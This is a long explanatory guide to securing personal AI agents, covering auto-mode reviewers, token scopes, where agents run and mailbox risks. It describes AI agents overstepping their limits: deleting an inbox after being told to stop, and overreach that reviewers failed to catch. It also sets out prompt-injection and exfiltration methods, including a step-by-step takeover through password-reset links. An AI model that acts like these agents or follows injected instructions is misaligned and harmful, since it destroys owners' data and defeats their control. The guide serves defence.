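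Review has two stages. A quick check gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, the model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. In Anthropic's March tests, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. Adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreach that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

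The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in 52 real cases where an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

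The developer could easily run into this problem if she tells her agent to tidy the old uploads. The reviewer can recognize that deleting them is risky and that she asked for something of the kind, but her messages may not show whether she meant to include the folder with the only copies of the product photographs.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try another route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", which are actions the reviewer should never approve whatever the user says, such as sending secrets outside. A model still has to recognise these actions, so hard denies are not hard limits in the sense used here.

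### Why the miss rates range from under 1% to 81%

In an independent test in April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a far worse figure than Anthropic's. The test used 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open exactly what the agent could touch, how far the effects could spread or how risky the action was. A comparable request from the developer would be "remove the old test server" when her account has three of them and one belongs to a client.

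The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authorisation (95% confidence interval: 73.8% to 87.4%). Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports 115 misses in 142 unauthorised actions and identifies the tested version as Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the same model Anthropic's reviewer used in March.

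The published figures imply that 51 of the 115 misses were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allowed without review. Ji and colleagues explain that agents often edited a file directly when the command they expected to use wasn't available. The reviewer examined the other 64 actions and let them through. It missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it examined but also blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones, so making it stricter wouldn't have been a simple fix.

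Ji and colleagues don't think their figure contradicts Anthropic's, because the two tests used different kinds of cases. All of theirs were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic's 52 cases were probably less so, since each entered the collection only because somebody noticed the overreach and objected.

| Test in 2026 | Version tested | Dangerous cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Claude Code auto mode, Sonnet 4.6 reviewer | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
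| Anthropic, March | The same | 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Claude Code auto mode with Sonnet 4.6 | 142 unauthorised actions after ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April | Codex Auto-review, GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewer | Invented cases of overreach | 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April | The same | Invented prompt injections that steal data or run an attacker's code | 0.7% |
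| Anthropic, August | Claude Code auto mode, mid-2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |

Each row is based on different cases, so the rows don't form a ranking or a record of progress. Reviewers do well when an action is plainly dangerous but poorly when the right decision depends entirely on what the user meant.

Even for prompt injection, a reviewer's low miss rate on invented cases may not hold for other cases. In the Trajectory Labs test, 137 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and nearly a third as many, 42, still succeeded with Auto-review. In OpenAI's test, the reviewer missed less than 1%. The tests used different versions and different cases, so the figures don't contradict each other. But the attacks that fool a capable model are the more convincing ones, and they may fool a second model too. If so, multiplying the model's failure rate by the reviewer's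 would underestimate the owner's risk.

Anthropic has improved its reviewer since the spring, so the 81% figure describes an old version. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks adding synthetic attacks to records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code project is public or private. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, and it also did better on a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer may still be unable to work out what an ambiguous request meant, since more information about a project doesn't supply the user's intention.

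### Commands that hide their effects

A reviewer may also lack the information it needs to judge an action. Suppose the developer tells her agent to publish the shop's website by running a script in the project folder, but someone has changed the script so that it also deletes the source files. The command still matches the request, so a reviewer that sees only the request and the command can't detect the change.

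*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested automated review with 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. However, the researchers used another company's model as the reviewer and a third company's model as the agent, so the result is evidence about judging commands by their text, not about how well auto mode works as Anthropic ships it.

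Caper runs each command in a sandbox first and records what it changes. A reviewer model then reviews those changes and decides whether to keep or undo them. In tests by Caper's developers, it replaced the built-in reviewer in Claude Code, using the same models, and 6.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Caper flagged 2.0% of the matching safe tasks.

Letting the reviewer read more of the conversation was no substitute for Caper's report, because it made the reviewer more suspicious but no better at telling harmful tasks from their safe twins. In a related comparison, a reviewer without the report let fewer tasks end in harm when it read the full dialogue than when it read only the command, but it also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, up from 52.0%.

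Wu and colleagues built both Caper and this set of tasks, and their attackers didn't try to detect the sandbox or delay the damage. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, such as an email. But the weakness they found exists whether or not Caper works well. Willison describes a similar case, in which a project's instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before testing, and the program steals the user's data. He isn't sure how any version of auto mode could prevent this.

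An approval prompt that shows the developer only the command has the same defect. Reading the command more carefully won't help her, because the dangerous part is in a file she hasn't opened. Some other requests contain nearly everything she needs to know. A draft email shows its text, recipient and attachments, and a payment request shows the amount and the account. Her approval is a better check on these actions than on a command that starts a program.

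### From coding to everyday errands

Automated review is now also for people who aren't programmers. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode had already been on by default in its Claude Science app since 21 October, according to Anthropic (2026). It is also now the built-in default in Claude Code on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

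Anthropic notes that its August data apply only to Claude Code. The Trajectory Labs test included browser tasks, but the study of 1,053 testers and the comparison of real sessions concerned coding. It isn't clear how well the results apply to an agent that answers mail and books travel. A coding agent can often restore an earlier version of a file, but an agent can't undo a message that a client has read. A reviewer may also find it easier to recognise the harm in a command that deletes a database than in a polite email that reveals one client's budget to another.

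Anthropic's Cowork app has a built-in browser with checks that compare the agent's actions with the user's request. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* says these measures reduce the risk of prompt injection but "can't eliminate it", and recommends starting with trusted sites.

Owners can still change the setting. The browser extension Claude in Chrome offers manual approval, auto mode and a mode that skips all approvals. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that nothing automatically checks the agent's actions when approvals are skipped, though some websites still require the user's approval for every action. Someone who finds manual prompts tiresome is better off switching to the automated reviewer than skipping all approvals.

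### Which decisions are worth the owner's attention

The developer can read a few requests a day properly, but not hundreds. Keeping a human in the loop, as official advice recommends, protects her only if she reads what she approves. She needs requests she can judge as well as fewer of them, because even early in a session the paid testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

The user is better placed than any reviewer to judge an action when that judgment depends on what she meant. Before a task with a vague target, she can ask the agent to list the exact files, bookings or people it will affect, and correct the list. Approving a plan lets her catch misunderstandings before the agent acts on them, but it doesn't protect her if the agent is hijacked afterwards.

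The agent should also ask for the developer's approval when she couldn't undo the action or when someone else would bear the loss. Such actions include sending a client's documents to a new recipient, paying an unfamiliar account, changing the live shop and deleting anything that has no separate backup. Anthropic says its auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. If the agent asks to run a script, she should ask to see what it would change, for example by having it run on a copy of the shop first.

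Granting a permanent permission needs more thought than approving a single action, because clicking "always allow" once can approve hundreds of later requests, as Matt Robb discovered when Muse gave out his address. The user should decide when she isn't in the middle of a job, and limit the permission to one narrow operation. "Always allow the agent to read this folder" may be fine, but a rule that covers every Python command lets the agent do almost anything.

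She should also take it seriously when an automated reviewer hands a decision back to her, which happened three times in 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot. A request that follows several blocks may be harmless, but the reviewer has already detected something that looked wrong, so she should find out why the agent wants to take the action before she lets it continue.

She can leave most other actions to the reviewer, including reading project files, running familiar tests and editing files whose earlier versions she can restore. If her product has no automated reviewer, she can reduce approval prompts by a similar amount by letting the agent act freely in a restricted workspace.

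Some actions are too dangerous to depend on anyone's judgement. If one wrong approval could destroy the client's shop, a reviewer that catches 89% of dangerous commands still leaves a risk she can't accept, and so does checking them herself when she is tired. For those actions, she needs to set a hard limit on the agent or do the job herself.

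## Where the agent runs and whose credentials it holds

A hard limit works only if the agent can't bypass it. Suppose the developer gives her agent a token that can edit one page of the client's shop. If the agent runs on her laptop with all her permissions, it may find her administrator login in a saved file and use that instead. So she also has to decide which machine the agent runs on and which credentials it can find there.

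### Least privilege

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This principle of least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to investigate when somebody misuses a privilege.

To change the delivery time from "three" to "five", the agent has to read the client's request, edit one page and publish it. With the developer's full rights, it could also read every other client's files, send mail in her name and delete the server. It doesn't need these extra rights for the task, and a hijacked agent could use any of them.

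The principle is harder to apply to a personal agent than to a payroll program, which does the same thing every month, because an instruction like "Handle small client requests" might require almost anything. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal published by the internet company Cloudflare, suggests attaching permissions to a task instead of to the agent. In one example, an agent may read three named database tables for the next ten minutes, and the software refuses everything else. Permissions can also shrink during a task. For instance, once the agent has read protected data, it may lose access to outside addresses until somebody authorises a new task.

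Silverlock writes for organisations, which have staff to draw up such policies. The developer can get some of the benefit by setting up a separate agent for each recurring job, such as one that edits the shop and another that sorts receipts.

### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its privileges even if nobody has broken into it. Norm Hardy (1988) gave the standard example in *The Confused Deputy*. A company's shared computer had a compiler, a program that turns written code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in the directory where it recorded statistics, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

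Hardy traced the problem to the compiler acting for two parties, with authority from each. It had no way to specify whose authority it was using when it opened a file.

An agent with its owner's full rights has the same problem whenever it handles somebody else's request. A client who emails "please send me the login for the server" has no access to the server, but the agent does. If the agent complies, the mail provider delivers its reply because the agent sent it with the owner's valid token. The agent is also easier to misuse than the compiler was, because an attacker can persuade it to do things that no programmer planned.

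Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. To write output to a particular file, a user would have to give the compiler a capability for that file. The trick with the billing file would fail because the user had no capability for it.

By the same logic, an agent acting on a client's email should have only that client's authority. Emails don't carry permissions, but the developer can approximate this by handling each client's requests in a session that can open only that client's folder. Narrow grants aren't enough if one session covers every client. The agent may legitimately need two clients' folders in the same week, and one client could then persuade it to reveal the other's plans.

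### Comparing three places to run an agent

An owner can run an agent on her everyday computer, on a separate machine, or in the provider's cloud.

| Place | Who can read the data | Where the tokens are | What a break-in yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday computer | The owner and programs running under her user account | On her disk | The agent's tokens and her own files and saved logins |
| Separate machine or rented server | The owner and, if she rents it, possibly the hosting company | On that machine | The agent's tokens and whatever she has copied there |
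| Provider's cloud | The owner and the provider, within limits that the provider largely sets | In the provider's storage, plus a token on her devices that controls the agent | One owner's data, or many owners' data if the attacker gets past the barriers between them |

In all three cases, the model's supplier also receives the agent's context, unless the model runs locally.

### The owner's everyday computer

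According to OpenClaw's security page, the agent can run commands on the computer that hosts it and send messages as its owner. Its default settings are designed for one trusted operator. At first, only the owner's number can message the agent, and an unknown sender has to pair with it using a code that expires. These settings limit who can give the agent orders through apps such as WhatsApp, but they don't restrict whose emails and web pages it reads.

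OpenClaw's security also depends on the computer being free of malware. In a draft threat model from February, OpenClaw (2026) acknowledges that the program stores tokens as plain text. The only protection it lists is file permissions, which determine which user accounts can open a file. Malware running under the owner's account has her permissions, so it can copy every token. Installed skills can copy the tokens too, because they run with the agent's privileges.

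According to the security page, OpenClaw asks before it runs a command that isn't on an approved list. But according to the threat model, attackers may be able to disguise a command to get past the list, and commands can run directly on the host without a sandbox. The developers may have fixed some of these weaknesses since February.

OpenClaw advises owners to keep secrets out of the workspace, the folder where the agent works, but this does little good if the agent's commands can read the rest of the disk. The developer's laptop holds her browser's saved logins and her clients' code, so she would need a sandbox or a separate user account to keep the agent from reading them.

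### A separate machine or rented server

An agent running on a spare computer or a rented server can't read the files on the developer's laptop. If it deletes everything it can find, she loses only what she copied to that machine. But she can easily weaken this separation, for example by signing in to her usual browser there, which may copy her saved passwords to the new machine.

A rented server also needs maintenance. OpenClaw's threat model describes attackers scanning the internet for exposed gateways. The gateway is the part of the program that receives messages, and by default it accepts connections only from the same machine. An owner who opens it to reach the agent from her phone has to secure that connection herself and install updates promptly. The hosting company may also be able to read the server's disk.

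Moving the agent off the laptop protects the files there, but not online accounts. If the agent has a token that can read, send and delete all the developer's mail, a hijacker can do the same damage to her mailbox wherever the agent runs.

### The provider's cloud

Muse runs in Meta's cloud, where each owner gets their own virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes a system designed on the assumption that the agent may be under attack. The agent runs in a closed-off compartment of the virtual machine, along with its files and the commands it executes. It can have administrator rights there without having them over the rest of the machine, where the most security-sensitive services run. The agent also can't override the Sentinel, which checks its outgoing traffic.

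With OpenClaw, the owner mostly has to trust the agent and her own computer, while with Muse she has to trust Meta's barriers. The wall around the compartment is a hard limit, but Meta (2026) calls the Sentinel an agent, which suggests that a model makes some of its decisions. If so, the Sentinel can make the same kinds of mistakes as any automated reviewer.

Meta has paid outside researchers about $1.2 million for 64 valid reports of flaws in Muse, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. The largest award, $300,000, was for a flaw in a login check about four months before launch. The check trusted requests that carried a label added by another program on the same machine. After Meta changed the system, requests from outside could carry the label too. Like Hardy's compiler, the service then used its own authority to carry out a stranger's request, and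 a researcher was able to read conversations and tokens on employees' test machines.

Meta's engineers also had to fix flaws in the software that separates the virtual machines, weeks before launch. At least one flaw could have given a Muse user access to sensitive internal databases, according to *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch* adds that escaping a virtual machine can also let an attacker reach those of other users. A single anonymous source at Meta called the fix hasty and said many leading engineers thought a major breach was inevitable.

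After launch, a researcher found that a malicious web page could expose the private emails and files on an owner's virtual machine. The attack required the owner to ask Muse to process the link and then choose "allow" on a prompt that contained a security notice, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. In response, Meta made its warnings more prominent. This may help, but the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

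These findings don't show that Muse is less secure than an agent on a laptop. Large rewards attract researchers, and someone who runs OpenClaw at home has no security team to fix what researchers find. For an owner who doesn't want to maintain a server, the provider's cloud is probably safer against outside attackers than her everyday computer. But a breach at the provider could expose many customers at once, which makes the provider a more valuable target, and no setting on her account would prevent such a breach.

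Shivam reports that Gemini Spark also relies on Google's cloud, app permissions that the owner controls, and approval prompts. If the developer already keeps her mail and files with Google, using Spark gives an agent access to them without adding another company, but she still has to choose the agent's permissions carefully.

If the developer lets one of OpenAI's Dots control her laptop, the Dot's own cloud computer no longer protects the files there.

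### The Muse token on the Mac

A cloud agent still leaves a valuable credential on its owner's devices, because the app needs a token to control the agent. On 21 September 2026, the security researcher Patrick Wardle published a way to capture Muse's token on a Mac. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) explains that malware could change an undocumented setting so that the app contacted the attacker's server when transcribing speech. The attacker could then use the token to control the agent.

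Wardle used a compromised Muse session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on it. He also showed that an attacker could write files or take photos, according to Digital Trends' *Meta's Muse AI agent is a big hit*.

This was a researcher's demonstration, not a known theft from a customer. The attack required malware already running under the owner's account. Meta described the risk as low and removed the setting within a day. But the malware needed no special macOS permissions, and the token gave it powers that the owner had granted only to Muse, including access to another device. Wardle also found that tricking the owner into running a command could be enough to hijack the account.

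An owner can reduce this kind of risk by signing in to the agent on fewer devices and signing out of any she no longer uses. If she controls it from a phone, she may not need the desktop app.

### What the provider may do with the data

Barriers that keep attackers out don't necessarily stop the provider from accessing user data. When Muse launched, Meta limited employees' access to this data through company policy instead of encryption, according to AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*. That protection depended on Meta keeping the policy and employees following it.

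The version of Muse that only the user can decrypt, which Meta planned to introduce later in 2026, is supposed to remove this dependence. Meta recruited Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of Signal, to design it. The company promised to publish the design and submit it to independent audits, but gave no timeline for either.

The audits would need to cover what happens when the model reads the data. Sheasha notes that the launch version sends limited data out of the virtual machine for the model to process, and a model can't ordinarily work on encrypted text. Even perfect encryption wouldn't stop a hijack, because the agent has to be able to read its owner's mail.

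Meta may also use people's interactions with Muse for training unless they opt out. Models can reproduce passages from their training data, and deleting a conversation doesn't undo training that has already happened, so the developer should opt out before she connects her mailbox. Opting out doesn't stop Meta from storing or processing the data to run the service.

The provider's plans for making money also matter. Muse has no advertising, but Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company was exploring commerce opportunities, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). If Meta earns money from purchases, it may have the same conflict of interest that Walmart has with its shopping agent.

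An owner can learn more about these risks from a provider's technical documents than from its advertising. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* compared Meta's consumer announcement with its engineering post from the same day. The terms "risk", "attack", "attacker", "mistake", "untrusted" and "prompt injection" appear 39 times in the engineering post and never in the announcement.

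### Lending the owner's accounts or giving the agent its own

When an agent uses its owner's accounts, other people and services usually can't tell whether the agent or the owner acted. According to Search Engine Journal, only the engineering post mentions that websites treat Muse's activity as its owner's. If the developer's agent sends a rude email from her address, the client has good reason to think she wrote it. If the agent deletes a file, the shop's log may show only her name.

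Some services object to this arrangement. Digital Trends reports that Amazon blocked Muse for using the site without identifying itself as an AI agent or getting Amazon's permission. People who tried to shop through Muse learned that it violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Before an owner lends an agent her account with a shop or bank, she should check whether the terms allow it.

Alternatively, the developer can treat the agent more like a new assistant: she can give it its own email address, share one calendar and one project folder with it, and create a separate account for it in the shop's software. It can then change only what she has shared. The shop's log will show which changes the agent made, and she can disable its account without locking herself out.

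A separate mailbox also keeps the agent away from the password-reset messages for her bank, her cloud account and almost everything else, which go to her main mailbox. The agent's mailbox receives only what people send there and what she forwards.

Giving the agent its own accounts makes it less useful. It can't check what its owner promised a client last March unless she forwards the message. Clients may ignore or distrust mail from an unfamiliar address, and some services charge for a second user or don't offer one with limited rights. She also has to keep deciding what to share, which takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

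Purchases are easier, because the agent can have its own means of payment without its own account. Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that issues a one-time card for a purchase and hides the owner's real card details. A thief who copies the card number after the purchase can't use it. But the shop can't tell from the number whether the owner wanted the item, so she still has to check the purchase before she approves it.

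Separate accounts also don't prevent mistakes or hijacks. If the developer forwards a confidential contract to the agent, it can leak the contract from its own address. If the agent's account in the shop's software can change prices, a malicious email could make it change them. The developer's clients may treat a promise from the agent as a promise from her, perhaps rightly.

The separation also fails if the accounts still have a hidden connection, as Shane Mac's two bots did. For example, if the agent can read the mailbox the developer uses to recover her passwords, it can take over her accounts whatever name it signs in with.

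### Keeping tokens narrow and out of the model's view

Whichever accounts the agent uses, its tokens should permit as little as possible. The service decides which scopes the owner can choose, and these may be too broad. If the mail provider offers only "read all mail" or nothing, the owner can't limit the token to one client's messages, but can give the agent a separate mailbox that receives only those messages.

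A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy. If a token expires after ten minutes, an attacker who finds it in last month's backup can't use it. Silverlock also recommends tying each token to a second key, held by the agent's software and never shown to the model, so that a stolen token doesn't work by itself. Owners of consumer products can rarely choose either feature. Many services also issue a long-lived token that the software uses to obtain new short-lived ones, and a thief who copies the long-lived token can use it to obtain them too.

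A credential proxy protects tokens by keeping them away from the model. Muse uses one, AI Central reports. Suppose the developer's agent has to update the shop through such a proxy:

1. The model writes a request that contains a meaningless placeholder instead of the token.
2. The request leaves the agent's enclosure and reaches the proxy, which is ordinary software that holds the real token.
3. The proxy checks that the request is going to the shop, replaces the placeholder with the token and sends the request on.
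4. The shop's reply goes back to the model without the token.

If an email tricks the agent into sending its token to a stranger, the stranger receives only the placeholder. But a hijacked agent can still misuse the token without seeing it. If the agent sends a request through the proxy to delete every product in the shop, and the token's scope allows this, the proxy will add the token as usual. This is known as the confused deputy problem, and it means the token still needs a narrow scope.

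Secrets can also reach the model in ordinary content. Muse filters one-time passcodes out of emails before the agent reads them, but a researcher earned $90,000 for showing that specially formatted text could get past the filter, eWEEK reports. Meta says it has fixed the weakness. A proxy wouldn't have helped, because the passcodes were in the emails, not among the agent's stored credentials.

The developer should create a separate connection for each agent, even if two agents use the same service. If they share a token, she can't cut one off without disconnecting the other, and the service's log may not show which of them acted. A shared token also tends to give each agent more access than it needs, because it has to cover everything that either agent needs.

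### Revoking access

To cut off an agent, the owner should cancel its access at the service that issued the token, for example in the mail provider's list of connected apps. Pressing "disconnect" in the agent's app may only delete the app's copy of the token. A copy held by an attacker may keep working until it expires or the mail provider cancels it.

Some access doesn't appear in that list. If the agent signed in through a browser, the owner needs to sign out of all sessions at that website and, if the agent could have seen the password, change it. Changing the password alone may leave existing tokens and sessions active. She should also sign out every device that controls the agent, since a token like the one Wardle captured is separate from the tokens for her mail and files.

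If she suspects malware on her laptop, she should do all this from another device, because the malware could capture her new password as she types it. She has to ask the provider separately to delete what it has stored.

The developer can test the procedure before she gives the agent anything important. She connects the agent to an account with nothing private in it, cancels the connection at the service, and asks the agent to read a new message. If the agent can still read it, she needs to find the remaining connection before she gives the agent access to her real mailbox.

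## Email, calendar and messages

Connecting her main mailbox probably gives an agent more access than anything else the developer can grant with a single click. Like Meta's hypothetical Email-Bot, an agent that reads and sends her mail takes in text from strangers, sees private data and can send that data out. The mailbox holds years of contracts, quotes and private letters, and anything sent from it goes out in her name. It also receives the links and codes that give access to most of her other accounts.

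### From reading mail to controlling another account

Most online services let a customer who has forgotten her password set a new one through a link that they email to her. Anyone who can read the email can use the link. Suppose an attacker has hijacked an agent that can read the developer's mail and open web pages:

1. The attacker goes to the company that hosts the client's shop, enters the developer's email address and clicks "forgot password".
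2. The company emails her a reset link.
3. The agent reads the email and passes on the link, for example inside a web address that it opens.
4. The attacker opens the link and chooses a new password.
5. The developer can no longer log in, and the attacker controls the shop's servers.

The attacker needed only her email address, which is on her website. The agent had no permission to send mail and no access to the hosting account. Reset links usually expire, often within an hour or a day, but an agent that checks for new mail every few minutes can read one before it does. If the agent can also delete mail, it can remove both the reset email and the notice about the changed password before she sees them.

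A second login step may stop the attacker if the code comes from an app on the user's phone, which the agent can't reach. But an emailed code arrives in the mailbox the agent is reading. In June 2026, researchers described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since fixed, that exposed security codes, emails and files after a single click, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026).

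An agent could also use an emailed code without asking its owner, even with no attacker involved. When a website asks for a login code, the agent Instinct texts its owner for it, according to *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent* by Fingerprint, a company that sells bot detection. The text works like an approval prompt, because the login can't continue until the owner replies. If the website emails the code and the agent can read the mailbox, it doesn't need to ask. It could then reset a forgotten password or open a new account to finish an errand, which would be overreach if the owner hadn't agreed to it.

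The best protection is a second mailbox that no agent can read. The developer can make it the recovery address for her bank, her cloud account and the company where she registered her domain name, since anyone who controls the domain can redirect her mail. Changing these settings may take an afternoon, and some services send reset links only to the address she logs in with. For those services, she can change the login address too, or add a login step that doesn't depend on email, after checking that a reset link can't bypass it. Filtering codes out of mail before the agent reads it protects her less, as the gap in Muse's filter showed.

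### Ranking the grants

The table ranks eight mailbox grants from smallest to largest. The last two columns, based on Google's and Microsoft's developer documentation, show whether a token's scope can enforce each grant. Where it can't, the owner needs an intermediary, which is ordinary software that holds the broad token and lets the agent do only some of what the token permits.

| Grant | What a hijacked agent could do | Gmail | Microsoft 365 |
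|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded messages only | Misuse those messages | Second mailbox | Second mailbox |
| One label or folder | Misuse everything filed there | Intermediary | Intermediary |
| Reading everything | Misuse the whole archive, reset links and codes | Read-only scope | Read-only scope |
| Drafting | Put false bank details in a reply that the owner then sends | Intermediary, because the drafting scope can also send | A scope that can't send but can delete |
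| Sending to known contacts | Deceive clients, or show one client another's mail | Intermediary | Intermediary |
| Sending to anyone | Forward whatever it can read to the attacker | Send-only scope | Send-only scope |
| Deleting | Destroy records and remove warnings | A scope that moves mail to the bin but can also send | The same scope as drafting |
| Changing filters or forwarding | Hide or copy future mail, even after losing access | A settings scope for filters; ordinary apps can't add forwarding addresses | A settings scope that includes forwarding rules |

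The risk increases most when access expands from one folder to the whole mailbox, because the agent can then read password reset links. Both providers also offer a narrower scope that shows the sender, date and subject line but not the message text. This is enough for an agent that only alerts the developer when a certain client has written. It isn't completely safe, because some services put the login code in the subject line.

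Gmail's scopes combine permissions that most people would expect to be separate. A token that can save a draft can also send it. To file a receipt under a label, an agent needs a scope that also lets it read mail, send it and move it to the bin. If a product promises to file receipts and never send anything, that promise depends on the product's own software, because Google's scope allows sending. Microsoft separates drafting from sending, but its drafting scope also allows deletion.

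Neither provider has a scope that limits who can receive the agent's mail. An owner who can program could write a small intermediary program that checks each recipient against a fixed list. The agent must not be able to edit that list, so the owner's address book is a poor choice if the agent can add contacts. An owner who can't program has to rely on the agent's own settings or send the drafts herself.

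Deleting ranks as riskier than sending because a hijacker who can delete mail can hide everything else they do. An owner with a complete backup of her mail might reasonably consider sending riskier.

Filters and forwarding come last because a rule stays in force after the owner revokes the agent's token. Microsoft warns in its documentation that an app with the settings scope can create rules that forward mail, even though the scope doesn't let the app send mail directly. Google doesn't let ordinary apps add a forwarding address, but a filter that sends the bank's warnings to the bin could still do harm. After a suspected hijack, the developer should check her filters and forwarding addresses as well as her connected apps.

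Scopes limit an agent only if it connects with a token that has them. Some agents that people run at home instead use a password to connect through IMAP, an older protocol for mail programs, and can then read and delete everything in the mailbox.

A second mailbox is the simplest solution for someone who doesn't want to write software. The developer can set up a filter that forwards mail from three named clients to her agent's own address, so that it can handle their small website requests. Naming the senders is safer than forwarding everything with exceptions, because she would sooner or later forget to exclude something like a password reset email. The forwarded mail is still untrusted, but a hijacked agent could read only those clients' recent requests there instead of her whole archive.

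Access to the full mailbox is also hard to take back. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* reports that testers of Instinct raised concerns about privacy. In August 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, listed a report that after a founder disconnected Instinct from Google, it summarised the founder's emails from retained copies.

### The researcher whose agent cleared her inbox

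In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her inbox. She had used the same workflow for weeks on a small "toy" inbox. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she had then asked the agent to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so.

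The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* reports that Yue's screenshots show the agent proposing to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Yue repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut down its processes.

Yue blamed compaction, in which the agent's software replaces earlier text with a shorter version when a session grows too long for the model to read at once. She said her real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and her instruction to wait was lost. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that the instruction could be lost because it was only in the chat.

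Compaction is a plausible cause, but there may have been others. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had already removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said yes and admitted violating it. Her question repeated the instruction, so this answer doesn't count against her explanation that compaction was the cause.

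The evidence comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots. TechCrunch couldn't independently verify exactly what happened, according to AIChief's *Meta AI researcher's inbox overrun by rogue agent*, and the title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only a reported attempt to delete her mail. Still, she had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her. She called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*).

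The size of the loss is less certain. A speaker at Mobile World Congress said the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while the agent told Yue it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. None of these reports mentions whether she recovered the emails. Archived mail stays in the account, and many providers keep trashed mail for about a month, so she could probably have restored most of it if she acted in time.

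Yue had asked for suggestions, which the agent could make just by reading her mail. If the agent had held a read-only token, her mail provider would have refused every deletion, regardless of what the agent had forgotten. Afterwards the agent wrote her rule into its memory file. A rule stored there survives compaction, but the agent can still fail to follow it.

Weeks of testing gave her false confidence because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. An owner who tests an agent on a small sample should keep the same hard limits when she gives it access to her real data.

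The owner should also know how to stop the agent when she isn't at its computer. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue OpenClaw has a built-in "stop" command. The owner can also cancel the agent's token from her phone, but some services keep accepting a cancelled token for a short time, so it makes sense to try both.

### Mail that goes only to the owner

An agent that can email only its owner may still leak data. In May 2026, researchers showed that emails Microsoft's Copilot Cowork sent to its own user could do this through images that loaded when the user opened the message. Until then, Microsoft had treated permission to send such emails as one of the smallest grants.

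The attack could expose whole files as well as short pieces of text. Willison (2026) explains in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Microsoft's file storage can create download links that work without a login, so a hijacked agent could leak a link and anyone who had it could fetch the file. PromptArmor, which did the research, adds in its own report of the same title that Teams messages were approved automatically too, and that the attack often succeeded even against leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7.

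To guard against such leaks, the developer can turn off automatic loading of outside images, which most mail programs allow. She should also be wary of links in the agent's messages. If the agent sends her a daily summary, plain text is the safest format.

### Calendar invitations

Strangers can often write to a calendar as well as an inbox. Anyone who knows the developer's email address can send her an invitation, and some calendars display it before she accepts. The title, location and description can contain instructions for an agent. If she asks "What do I have on Thursday?", the agent may read a stranger's text along with her own appointments.

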